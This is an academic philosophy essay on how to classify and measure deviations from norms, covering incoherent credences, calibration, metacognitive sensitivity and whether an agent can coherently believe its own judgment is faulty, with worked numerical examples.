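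The case for necessity is better. Fleig-Goldstein argues that an agent that gives up as soon as things get difficult has at most a flimsy aspiration, and Bilgrami's requirement that one try to do better also supports necessity. But an agent can try to do better without doing as well as it can. A student might care about getting her sums right, accept every correction, and still use a calculator clumsily when given one. She falls short of the best available strategy, but it would be strange to say that she isn't committed. Fleig-Goldstein can say that her capacity is bounded, and that she would remain resource-rational after some other change. That makes the requirement easy to meet, and whether an agent meets it then depends mostly on a further decision about which bounds are acceptable. He thinks this decision may partly be a matter of social convention.

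Adaptability is therefore better treated as evidence of commitment than as commitment itself. Fleig-Goldstein makes the stronger claim that once we observe an agent adapting, we can deduce that it has at least a bounded commitment, and only the extent remains uncertain. But this deduction works only if the capacity to adapt is sufficient for commitment. Quaddition is also a problem for the deduction, because an agent that keeps getting sums below 57 right under pressure passes the tests for both adding and quadding. As evidence, though, testing for adaptability has an advantage over asking the agent, because it can expose apologies that lead to no improvement.

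### Kinds of deviation

An agent's judgment may breach a norm she holds because she *slips* in applying it or because she is *ignorant* of what it requires. Nye distinguishes basic normative questions, which ask what one should do or think in stipulated circumstances, from applied ones, which ask this about circumstances one still has to find out about. A pilot who knows that she needs a 30-minute fuel reserve by day, but miscalculates and thinks that 20 minutes' worth of fuel will last for 30, has answered the basic question correctly and the applied one wrongly. A pilot who thinks that the rule requires only 20 minutes has the basic question wrong. She can still hold the norm if she means to obey the fuel rules, whatever they are, and would accept correction about them.

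Some breaches are committed knowingly. The starving vegan who thinks it wrong to eat meat applies her norm correctly and eats meat anyway. Mistakes can also occur after the judgment, as when a pilot correctly decides how much fuel to order and then types the wrong figure. Frost (2012) develops the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in performance, like the pilot's, and mistakes in judgment.

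A breach may also lie in a *combination* of judgments, with no single one at fault. The court with inconsistent findings is an example, since a majority supported each finding. Norms for combinations come in two forms. Suppose Omar believes, for no good reason, that today is Sunday, and he knows that the bank is closed on Sundays. A *narrow-scope* requirement says that if he believes it is Sunday, he ought to believe that the bank is closed. A *wide-scope* requirement says that he ought to make the following true: if he believes it is Sunday, he believes that the bank is closed. Writing O for "he ought to make it true that", S for "he believes it is Sunday" and C for "he believes the bank is closed", the difference is where the O goes:

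- Narrow scope: if S, then O(C).
- Wide scope: O(if S, then C).

Omar can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by giving up his belief that it is Sunday. Under the narrow-scope requirement, as long as he has that belief, he ought to believe that the bank is closed, even though he has no good reason to think so. This looks wrong, and avoiding it is the main attraction of wide scope. But the wide-scope requirement doesn't determine which belief he should change, so he needs another norm, such as fit with the evidence, to decide. Bilgrami words the requirement in narrow-scope form, saying that if he believes that there is a table in front of him, he ought to believe what this implies.

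An agent can also misunderstand a norm she holds, so that a judgment breaches the norm but not her understanding of it, or the reverse. The pilot who thinks a 20-minute reserve is enough by day may decide to leave with 25 minutes. Her decision breaches the rule but passes her own check. Another pilot, who confuses the daytime rule with the 45-minute rule for night flights, may decide to leave by day with 35 minutes. Her decision complies with the rule but fails her own check. An agent can only compare her judgments with a norm as she understands it, so she can make the comparison correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. The norm itself may also be mistaken, even if she understands it correctly.

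### Blame and excuse

Someone who breaches a norm with an excuse has still breached it. Malmgren (2019), in *On fundamental responsibility*, distinguishes breaching a norm blamelessly from not being subject to it. If someone steps on a ladybug that she couldn't have been expected to see, she may have done something wrong but has an excuse. If ladybugs were completely undetectable, there would arguably be no norm against stepping on them, even if people's feet happened to twitch whenever they came down towards one, so that the ladybugs usually escaped. Malmgren argues that a norm can govern what people do only if they can tell when they are doing it.

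Malmgren thinks norms apply to beliefs because we can change our beliefs by deliberating and can usually tell what we believe and why. Having a headache or being over forty doesn't breach a norm, because we can't change either just by deliberating. Small children can deliberate in a simple way, but she thinks they aren't yet responsible for their beliefs because they can't reflect on them.

Whether a judgment needs an excuse depends on the norm. The pilot with the stuck gauge satisfies "believe what your evidence supports", but her false conclusion violates "believe only what you know", since nobody can know something false. Philosophers who defend this stricter norm often call reasonable false beliefs excusable rather than justified, and *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (2026) defends their use of that category.

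Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by the constraint that caused them. If a driver misses a change in the speed limit because another car is overtaking dangerously, his failure is excusable. If he misses it because he is upset about work, it is forgivable, and he deserves a ticket. If he is drunk and does the same thing twice more, he should lose his license. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the main difference is whether the agent can reasonably be expected to improve, and that someone who can't improve enough is incompetent rather than blameworthy. That seems too kind to the drunk driver, whom most people would blame more than the upset one.

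Leaving aside how large each deviation is, we can sort four faulty judgments as follows.

| Judgment | Source of the fault | Where it lies | What it breaches | Is there an excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, who knows he should carry, answers 28 to 19 + 19 | Slip | One judgment | The rule, and the rule as he understands it | Not much of one, if practice would help |
| A pilot who thinks the daytime reserve is 20 minutes decides to leave with 25 | Ignorance | One judgment | The rule only | No, if she could easily have looked it up |
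| A pilot who thinks the daytime reserve is 45 minutes decides to leave with 35 | Ignorance, and disregard for the rule as she understands it | One judgment | Only the rule as she understands it | No |
| A woman believes that she is healthy and, without realizing it, also believes that she is sick | Slip, because she doesn't notice the conflict | A combination | Consistency, which she accepts | Possibly |

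The woman in the last row, Bilgrami's example, sincerely says she believes her health is fine, but her friends can see from her behavior that she is anxious about it. On Bilgrami's view, she has the belief she reports, though her anxiety shows that she isn't living up to it, and she also has a conflicting belief that she is unaware of. Malmgren allows that blameless ignorance of one's own beliefs can be an excuse. But Bilgrami suggests that the woman may have suppressed the conflicting belief because she finds it uncomfortable, or because she is busy and doesn't want to be bothered. Whether she has an excuse then depends on how easily she could have noticed the belief, and her friends may be better placed to judge that than she is.

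## How can the size of a deviation be measured?

When Smith answers 28 instead of 38, he is off by 10. Few deviations have such an obvious numerical size. Philosophers and statisticians have studied the question mainly for incoherent credences, and even there they have several measures, which can rank the same two people in different orders.

Hardly anyone is perfectly coherent. If coherence is an ideal that people can only approach, we need to know what counts as getting closer. De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that standard theories sort credences into coherent and incoherent but do little to distinguish among the incoherent ones.

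### Three measures of incoherence

Suppose Dana has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

We can measure an agent's incoherence by how much money an opponent could be sure of taking from her. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, and she thinks a bet is fair when its price matches her credence. She will then pay \$0.60 for a bet that pays \$1 if it rains, and another \$0.60 for a bet that pays \$1 if it doesn't. She spends \$1.20 and gets back \$1, so she loses \$0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*.

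The loss alone can't be the measure, because Dana would lose \$2 on bets ten times as large, with the same credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets. Dana scores 0.2 if we divide by the largest stake, here \$1, and 0.1 if we divide by the total of the stakes. They also consider dividing by what one side or the other could lose. This makes six options in all, and Dana's score ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 across them.

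De Bona and Staffel prefer to divide by the largest stake. Dividing by the amount the incoherent person could lose works badly for contradictions. Someone with a credence of 0.01 in a contradiction would pay one cent for a bet she can't win. She is sure to lose everything she risked, so she gets the maximum score of 1, just as she would if her credence were 0.9. Dividing by the total of the stakes, on the other hand, measures only the worst incoherence. Suppose Dana is also 0.6 confident that her train will be late and 0.6 confident that it won't. Her score would stay at 0.1 if we divided by the total, but would double from 0.2 to 0.4 if we divided by the largest stake.

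A second approach is to work out how far Dana would have to move to become coherent. We can treat her credences as the point (0.6, 0.6) and look for the nearest point whose coordinates add up to 1. On the ordinary straight-line or *Euclidean* distance, this is (0.5, 0.5), and the distance is

√((0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.6 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.141.

We could also add up the changes, which gives the *Manhattan* distance, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. This equals Dana's sure loss, and De Bona and Finger proved that the two are always equal for ordinary credences when no stake exceeds 1. However, more than one coherent point can be nearest by this measure. For example, Dana could also become coherent by moving to (0.4, 0.6), which is the same distance away.

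The third measure is how much inaccuracy she could have been certain of avoiding. The *Brier score* measures inaccuracy by taking the difference between each credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and adding up the squares. Lower scores are better. If it rains, Dana's score is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52,

and it is also 0.52 if it doesn't rain. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5 she would have scored 0.50 either way, so she has given up 0.02 for nothing. This is the square of her Euclidean distance. The philosopher Giacomo Molinari shows that such a link holds for a whole family of accuracy scores: the distance to the nearest coherent credences, in the sense of distance that goes with the score, equals the largest improvement the person could have been guaranteed.

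Suppose Eli is forecasting which of four teams will win a tournament and has a credence of 0.3 in each. His credences also add up to 1.2. He would pay \$1.20 for four bets, exactly one of which will pay \$1, so his sure loss is again 0.2. But the nearest coherent credences are 0.25 each, at a distance of only √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. His Brier score is 0.76 whoever wins, while credences of 0.25 would score 0.75.

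| Credences | Sure loss (largest stake 1) | Euclidean distance | Avoidable Brier inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: 0.6 in each of two outcomes | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.02 |
| Eli: 0.3 in each of four outcomes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Eli, if he raises each credence to 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.0144 |

Dana and Eli are equally incoherent by the betting measure, but Dana is more incoherent by the other two. Eli has spread the same excess over more credences, and squaring makes several small errors count for less than a few large ones. If he raises each credence to 0.31, he becomes more incoherent than Dana by the betting measure but remains less incoherent by the other two. Which of them is further off therefore depends on the measure we choose. If we use bets, we also have to choose how to scale the result. If we divide by the total of the stakes instead of the largest stake, Dana scores 0.1 and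 Eli 0.05.

### Arguments for each measure

De Bona and Staffel suggest starting with something good about coherent credences and choosing a distance measure on which getting closer to coherence brings more of that good. The reason to prefer one measure to another therefore has to come from what it tracks, such as betting losses or accuracy.

The argument for measuring deviation by betting losses is that people act on their credences, and credences that commit someone to a certain loss guide them badly. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, agrees that a sure loss is a defect but denies that its size measures how well credences guide action. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. If he moved both credences to 0.5, nobody could be sure of taking money from him. But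 suppose he must choose between a safe gamble, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Going by his credence of 0.2 in heads, Joshua picks the risky gamble, which is worth 4.6 on average given the real chances. With a credence of 0.5 he would pick the safe one, which is worth only 3.8. He would do better to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

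Konek adds that conspiracy theorists and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, may both be coherent, though the superforecasters' credences are much better guides to action. This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to using sure loss to measure practical value than to using it to measure incoherence. Staffel doesn't claim that an incoherent person should always move to the nearest coherent credences, and Joshua's evidence about the coin gives him a better option.

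The argument for avoidable inaccuracy is that credences are supposed to represent the world, and incoherent credences do this less accurately than they could. In an earlier paper, *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), De Bona and Staffel show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. Dana, for example, becomes steadily more accurate as her credences move straight towards (0.5, 0.5). But less incoherent people aren't always more accurate. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.15 in no rain is less incoherent than Dana by all three measures, but if it stays dry, her Brier score is about 1.53, which is worse than Dana's 0.52. Molinari concludes that people who care only about accuracy should think it generally better to be less incoherent if and only if they think it better to miss out on a smaller amount of guaranteed accuracy. The second view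 is plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

We square the errors instead of just adding them up because, with plain errors, an agent can expect to score better by pretending to be more certain than she is. Suppose Dana gives up her credence in no rain and keeps only her 0.6 in rain. If we scored her by the plain difference from the truth, she would expect an error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but only 0.4 if she pretended to be certain of rain. With squared errors, she expects to do best by sticking to 0.6. A score with this feature is *strictly proper*. De Bona and Staffel note that no strictly proper score of the usual additive kind corresponds to the Manhattan distance, so we can't reinterpret the betting measure as avoidable inaccuracy on such a score.

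Konek points out that strictly proper scores can also measure how well credences guide decisions. This gives the accuracy approach some practical support too, which would be a reason to prefer it if we had to pick one approach. But the accuracy approach doesn't settle on the Brier score in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions that single out the Brier score, one from Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one from D'Agostino and Sinigaglia. It also describes other sets that allow any continuous, additive, strictly proper score.

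### Calibration

Someone can be perfectly coherent and still be far too confident. Suppose Nadia makes 100 forecasts about unrelated matters. She has a credence of 0.9 in each and, as coherence requires, 0.1 in its negation, but only 70 of the forecasts come true.

A *calibration curve* shows, for each level of confidence, what share of a person's judgments at that level are true. For a perfectly calibrated person it is a straight line, with 90% of the judgments at 0.9 true and 60% of those at 0.6. Only 70% of Nadia's judgments at 0.9 are true, so she is overconfident by 0.2 at that level. If she knew this, she could use the curve to correct her next forecast.

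We can also express the cost as inaccuracy. Nadia's average Brier score per forecast is

(70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.25.

If Nadia had been 0.7 confident each time, her average inaccuracy would have been 0.21. That is 0.04 lower than it was, and 0.04 is the square of her overconfidence. If we count the negations too, as we did for Dana, her avoidable inaccuracy is 0.08, four times Dana's. But Dana could have discovered her mistake just by thinking about her credences, while Nadia had to wait for the outcomes.

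Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for Nadia's result over 100 forecasts. If each had an independent 90% chance of coming true, the probability of 70 or fewer doing so would be less than one in a million. Bad luck would be more plausible with only ten forecasts, since seven or fewer would come true about 7% of the time. Because luck affects a person's record, it helps to distinguish the record from the tendency behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt defines the curve by the objective probability that something is true given how confident the person is of it, and adds that nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own curve.

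The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) draws a similar distinction. A credence is *actually calibrated* if it matches the share of relevantly similar propositions that are true, and *hypothetically calibrated* if it matches the share that would be true in the long run as more such propositions were added. Someone who has a credence of 0.5 in heads for each of three tosses of a fair coin can't be actually calibrated, because three tosses can't land heads exactly half the time.

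Both definitions depend on which propositions count as similar. Suppose 50 of Nadia's forecasts were about the weather and 45 came true, while the other 50 were about elections and 25 came true. She is then perfectly calibrated about the weather and overconfident by 0.4 about elections. Defenders of calibration as a goal treat the grouping as part of the person's own state of mind, and don't claim that one grouping is correct. But this means two people with the same credences and the same results could differ in how well calibrated they are.

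### Counting and weighing breaches

For rules of conduct, the simplest measure is the number of breaches. Suppose two pilots must plan for a 30-minute fuel reserve by day. Over a year, one sets off ten times with a reserve of 29 minutes, and the other sets off once with a reserve of 5. The first pilot is ten times worse if we count breaches, but the second is worse if we add up the missing minutes, because she is short by 25 in total and the first by only 10.

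Two inspectors who count breaches from the same records should get the same answer. But counting treats a reserve of 29 minutes the same as no reserve at all. Weighting breaches by severity avoids this but requires a scale. Missing minutes are a natural choice for fuel, but the last few minutes of a reserve probably matter more than the first few, so adding up minutes may still understate the second pilot's deviation. Minutes also can't be used to compare a fuel breach with a missing logbook entry. The fuel rule only sets a threshold, so anyone who weighs breaches needs a further standard for how much each one matters.

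Some comparisons don't need weights. If one pilot has committed every breach that another has, plus a few more, she is further from complying with the rules. Like Fleig-Goldstein's ranking of commitments, this method leaves many pairs unranked. If the pilots fly different amounts, we also have to decide whether to compare their totals or their rates per flight.

### The quality of the self-assessor

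Psychologists call the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*. A student who gets half of his sums wrong may know exactly which half, while a pilot who rarely gets a fuel sum wrong may have no idea which of hers are wrong. The student deviates more from the norms of arithmetic, but he is better at assessing himself.

It is also different from calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who is 100% confident of every right answer and 99% confident of every wrong one. Her confidence separates the two perfectly, although she is overconfident about her mistakes. If Nadia had put 0.7 on all 100 of her forecasts, she would have been perfectly calibrated, but her confidence would not have helped identify the 30 that were false.

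We need to know both how many faulty judgments an agent catches and how many sound ones it rejects, since an agent that rejected all its judgments would catch every faulty one.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If we count only "high" ratings as endorsements, she endorses 60% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones. If we also count "medium", she endorses 80% and 40%. If we plot the first percentage in each pair against the second, and join the points to the corners where both percentages are 0% and where both are 100%, we get a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is 0.74, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ratings that carry no information give an area of 0.5, and ratings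 that separate right from wrong perfectly give 1.

The area doesn't change if the student becomes more confident across the board, as long as her ratings keep the same order. This is an advantage over a plain correlation between confidence and success, which response biases can distort, as Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition*. But drawing the curve requires knowing which judgments were faulty, which is easy when the norm is accuracy and there is an answer key. If the norm is fit with the evidence, a lucky guess counts as faulty, and someone has to decide independently which judgments the evidence supported.

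The area also tends to be larger when the questions are easier for the person answering them. Someone who can barely tell the options apart has little information about whether she chose correctly, so her ratings can't be very informative even if she uses all of it. Psychologists developed *meta-d′* to account for this.

The method starts with *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well someone does at a task with two possible answers. Suppose Vera decides whether X-rays show a fracture. She says "fracture" for 84% of the X-rays that show one and for 16% of those that don't. Then

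d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2,

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The idea is that each X-ray gives her an impression of some strength, and that the average impressions from broken and unbroken bones are two standard deviations apart. She says "fracture" when the impression is strong enough, and she should be most confident when it is far from her cutoff.

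Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as Vera's. If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1.5, her ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer who is worse at reading X-rays than she is. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives her *M-ratio*, 0.75. Suppose her colleague Will has a d′ and a meta-d′ of 1. Vera's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better than his do, but his M-ratio is 1, which means he makes full use of the little information he has. A ratio above 1 is possible if someone gets more information between answering and rating.

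Which of them is the better self-assessor depends on why we want to know. A hospital choosing which diagnoses to recheck needs ratings that pick out the mistakes, and Vera's do this better. A psychologist who wants to separate skill at self-assessment from skill at reading X-rays should use the M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean found that the two measures can also give opposite rankings for language models. In one test, Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether sentences came from speech or writing. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged whether sentences were positive or negative. Mistral had the higher M-ratio but the smaller area under the curve.

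The M-ratio relies on assumptions about how impressions vary, and it suits tasks with two possible answers better than open-ended ones such as working out a fuel load. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including these. To check that they measured what they should, he altered a few confidence ratings in real data, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones. All 17 scores fell. In one dataset, changing 2% of the ratings this way reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. But many measures depended strongly on how well people did at the task, and none had every property he wanted. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, so a person's score from one session may be a poor guide to their score in the next.

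## Can an agent coherently believe that its own judgment is faulty?

Nadia learns that only 70% of the forecasts she was 90% confident of came true. Several philosophers have argued that if she is coherent and knows how confident she is, she can't stay 90% confident of her next forecast while believing that 90% is too high.

### The anti-expert

Roy Sorensen calls someone an *anti-expert* about a claim, p, if she either believes p when it is false or fails to believe p when it is true. It is easy to think that someone else is an anti-expert. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* discusses Earl Conee's case of a neurologist who has to consider whether she is one herself. She has watched many trials of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. Then someone puts the device on her head and switches it on.

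Suppose she is consistent, knows what she believes, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. Let p be the claim that her brain is in that state.

- If she believes p, she knows that she believes it. She can't think that she is believing a falsehood, because she thinks p is true. She also can't think that she is missing a truth, because she knows she believes p. So she can't think she is an anti-expert.
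- If she doesn't believe p, she knows that too. She could then be an anti-expert only if p were true. So if she thinks she is one, she should conclude that p is true, and then she believes p after all.

In the second case she contradicts herself only if she draws the conclusion. Conee thought she could reasonably refrain from drawing it and suspend judgment about p. Sorensen called this a "low account of rationality", because she accepts both premises of a one-step argument and can see what follows. He thought she should refuse to believe that she is an anti-expert, however good the evidence looks, and should sooner conclude that the device is broken. He compared believing that she is an anti-expert to believing "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining", which may be true of a person but can't be true if she believes it.

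Raleigh replies that refusing isn't always possible. Suppose Selma considers judging "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in her mind at that moment, including the judgment. The judgment is false if she makes it, but if she doesn't, she is not in the state it would have put her in, so what she would have judged is true. Selma can work this out just by thinking, so she has no device to blame. She can easily avoid making the judgment, but then she is following Conee's advice, not Sorensen's.

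### The same limit for credences

True anti-experts must be very rare. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* distinguishes them from merely unreliable people, who are common but whose opinions carry little information. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) similarly distinguish faculties that track the truth poorly from faculties that tend to produce false beliefs. They also prove limits on how mistaken a person can think she is.

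Suppose Iris is 99% sure of q. To be coherent, she can give a credence of at most 1% to being wrongly sure of q, because she is wrongly sure only if q is false, and her credence that q is false must be 1%. If she gave 5% to being wrongly sure, she would have to give at least 5% to q being false, and so at most 95% to q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt also counts the opposite mistake, having a credence below 1% in q when q is true. Iris can rule this out if she is certain that her credence is high. If she is only 98% certain that it isn't below 1%, she can assign this mistake a probability of at most 2%, so the total probability of the two mistakes is at most 3%.

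There is a similar limit for a whole subject, such as geology, if we measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, as Egan and Elga do. If Iris has a credence of x in a claim and knows it, the inaccuracy she expects is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

This is never more than 0.25, the score she would get by assigning everything a probability of 0.5. So she can think that her opinions about geology are nearly worthless, but not that they are worse than having no opinion, even if anyone who checked her record could see that they were.

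Egan and Elga advise an agent who learns that she is an anti-expert to revise her opinions until she no longer is one. In their example, a geologist, Professor X, looks up the record of a Professor Z and finds that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. Then she discovers that she is Z. Her bad record is evidence that her present views are mistaken, so she should revise them. She can still coherently believe that she was an anti-expert until today.

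### Does she have a reason to revise?

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, objects that this advice gives Professor X no reason to follow it. If Professor X thinks that only her past self was an anti-expert, she has no reason to change her current beliefs, and if she thinks that she is one now, she is incoherent. Roush concludes that Professor X must be incoherent, revise her beliefs for no reason, or ignore the evidence.

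This seems too quick. Professor X still holds the beliefs on Z's list, but she has learned that most of them are false. That is a good reason to give them up, and she doesn't need to hold them for any time while also thinking them false.

The objection is stronger when the evidence is less specific. Egan and Elga describe someone with a failing memory who believes that a student's name is Sarah, and then overhears someone call her Kate. Suppose he is ten times as likely to hear this if her name isn't Sarah as if it is. If his credence was 0.99, it should fall to about 0.91. If he had already lowered it to 0.9 to allow for his memory, it should fall to about 0.47. But any counterevidence has more effect on a person who starts out less confident. Roush points out that the calculation doesn't explain why learning about his memory should have lowered his credence from 0.99 to 0.9, rather than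 to 0.95 or 0.6.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, rejects the claim that people like us can never rationally think ourselves anti-experts, and describes cases in which doing so makes real people more rational. This might happen with beliefs that people can't drop. Suppose a man can't stop believing that certain colleagues dislike him, although he knows that the ones he suspects usually turn out to like him. If he tells himself that he is an anti-expert about this, he may accept an invitation that he would otherwise refuse. He is still incoherent, but he is better off than if he had only the suspicion. Egan and Elga could accept this, because their limits apply to people who are coherent and know their own beliefs well.

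### Trusting one's own credences

To work out how far news of a fault should move someone, we need a principle that connects her credence in q with her opinions about that credence. We can write P(q) for her credence in q, and P(q | r) for her credence in q on the supposition that r is true. The simplest candidate is *synchronic reflection*:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x.

According to one principle, a person's credence in q should be x on the supposition that her credence in q is x. Bas van Fraassen first proposed a principle of this form for future credences, but that version has obvious exceptions. For example, someone who expects to take a drug that will convince her she can fly shouldn't conclude now that she will be able to. Many philosophers have found the principle almost impossible to deny for present credences, though. It also follows from coherence if the person is certain, and right, about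 what all her credences are, because supposing something she is already certain of doesn't change her credences.

*Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) gives a counterexample to synchronic reflection. Suppose psychologists tell Christensen that he, like millions of other people, probably has a credence of 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Even if they are right about his credence, the chance that he is the Messiah must be less than one in a million. That principle would require him, on that supposition, to put it at 0.0001. One might object that an ideally rational person would know her own credences without the psychologists. Christensen answers that even she wouldn't have good enough evidence to be absolutely certain that she had read her own mind correctly.

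This doesn't help most people who doubt themselves, because Christensen can still think that he probably doesn't have the credence he distrusts. Suppose instead that he does think he has it. He is planning a walk in London and suspects that he is too optimistic about the weather. His credence in sun is 0.8, he is 90% sure that it is 0.8, and he thinks that if it is 0.8, the chance of sun is only 0.6. Coherence would require his credence in sun to be between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, so he is incoherent in having a credence of 0.8.

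Christensen adds that he would have the same problem if he distrusted his wife's credence of 0.8 instead of his own, provided his own happened to be close to hers. He concludes that the respect we owe our own credences is really respect for evidence. If he thinks someone's confidence indicates a 0.6 chance of sun, and is nearly certain that they have that confidence, he should use that information whether the person is himself or someone else.

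### Deferring to an ideal reasoner

A person might instead compare her credence with the one that a maximally rational person would have in her situation, with the same evidence. If we write M for that person's credences, the principle is

P(q | M(q) = x) = x.

On this account, a doctor who hasn't slept can coherently doubt her own judgment. She can be 95% confident of her diagnosis while believing that a maximally rational subject would be only 70% confident, because the laws of probability don't require her credences (P) to match that subject's (M). The principle then gives her a reason to lower her confidence to 70%. But it doesn't help her find out how confident that subject would be, and Roush notes that a study couldn't easily find out either, because maximally rational subjects would be hard to recruit.

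M might also be unsure that she is maximally rational. Adam Elga shows why this matters using a more general principle, *Rational Reflection*:

P(q | E is ideal) = E(q),

where E is some particular set of credences. Let q be the claim that E is ideal. The left side is then 1, because any claim is certain on the supposition that it is true. So E must also give this claim a credence of 1, which means that an ideal reasoner would have to be certain that she was ideal. But she might have good reason to wonder whether someone had drugged her coffee. Elga therefore replaces the principle with *New Rational Reflection*:

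P(q | E is ideal) = E(q | E is ideal).

For example, suppose E has credence 0.8 that E is ideal, credence 0.95 in q given that E is ideal, and credence 0.7 in q given that E isn't. E's overall credence in q is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9. Someone who learns that E is ideal should adopt credence 0.9 in q on the old principle but 0.95 on the new one, because she has learned something E wasn't sure of.

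Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that the new principle still puts some things beyond doubt, such as the standard rule for updating on evidence, so it doesn't fully allow for an ideal reasoner who doubts that she is ideal. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz object that a person may be convinced that her credence is too high but have no idea how much lower it should be. Principles of this kind require her to adopt a weighted average of the possibilities, even though she isn't sure that her evidence supports that average.

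### Reliability as an objective probability

Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), compares a person's credence with how things tend to turn out. Suppose a witness to a murder is 90% confident that John did it. Then she learns that when witnesses like her are that confident, they are right only 70% of the time. If q is the claim that John did it, and PR stands for objective probability, Roush would write the witness's reliability as

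PR(q | P(q) = 0.9) = 0.7.

This is one point on the witness's calibration curve. Roush argues that the witness can coherently believe it while still being 90% confident, as long as she is at least slightly unsure about her credence or her reliability. The laws of probability govern how her credences fit together, but they don't connect her credences with objective probabilities. She does breach a further norm, David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, by which a person's credence should match what she takes the objective probability to be:

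P(q | PR(q) = y) = y.

For instance, someone who thinks a biased coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should be 70% confident of heads. Roush derives her rule from this principle in three steps.

1. Suppose that the witness's credence in q is 0.9, and that when it is 0.9, the objective probability of q is 0.7.
2. Then the objective probability of q is 0.7.
3. By the Principal Principle, her credence in q on this supposition should be 0.7.

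The general form, which Roush calls *Cal*, is

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

In standard Bayesian updating, or *conditionalization*, a person who learns something adopts the credences she already had on the supposition that it was true. So when the witness learns about her credence and her reliability, she should move from 0.9 to 0.7. Roush calls this revision rule *Re-Cal*. It would raise the credence of someone who was underconfident, and if someone was right only 10% of the time when her credence was 0.9, it would lower that credence to 0.1, which is a sensible way to treat the opinion of a near anti-expert.

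Roush later acknowledged a gap in step 2. The witness's having a credence of 0.9 doesn't by itself make it objectively probable that she has that credence. In *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017), Roush avoids the step by using a conditional version of the Principal Principle. Under this version, if a person supposes that B is true and that the objective probability of q given B is y, her credence in q should be y. Cal is a direct instance of this principle.

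She also extends the rule to people who aren't sure how reliable they are. Suppose a pilot is 99% confident that she has enough fuel, and half of the people at her altitude get hypoxia. There is then a 50% chance that her calculation was reliable, in which case 0.99 is right. If it wasn't, Roush assumes that the right credence could equally well be anywhere from 0 to 1, which averages 0.5. So the pilot's new credence is

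0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about unreliable calculations. A pilot who thought that hypoxia would impair her reasoning only slightly should keep her confidence much closer to 0.99, as Roush allows.

### Objections to Roush's rule

One objection is that the witness's self-doubt is incoherent. If she is certain of both her credence and her reliability, Cal requires her credence in q to be 0.7, but we have assumed that it is 0.9. Roush replies that a little uncertainty is enough to avoid the contradiction. But the arithmetic of Christensen's walk applies here too. Let c be the witness's credence that she is 90% confident and that people like her are right 70% of the time at that level. If she satisfies Cal, her credence in q is at most 0.7c + (1 − c), which reaches 0.9 only if c is no more than one third. So if she is half convinced that she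 is overconfident and still has a credence of 0.9, she can be coherent only by violating Cal. If she then learns that she is overconfident, conditionalization will take her to the credence she already had on that supposition, not to 0.7.

The rule does work if the witness starts out thinking that the 70% figure is unlikely and then learns that it is right. She goes from 0.9 to 0.7 in one step, so she is never both 90% confident and convinced that this is too high. Roush's view is therefore closer to Egan and Elga's than she suggests, since on both views a coherent person who has fully accepted what they have learned no longer has the faulty credence. But Roush also explains how much the person's credence should change and why.

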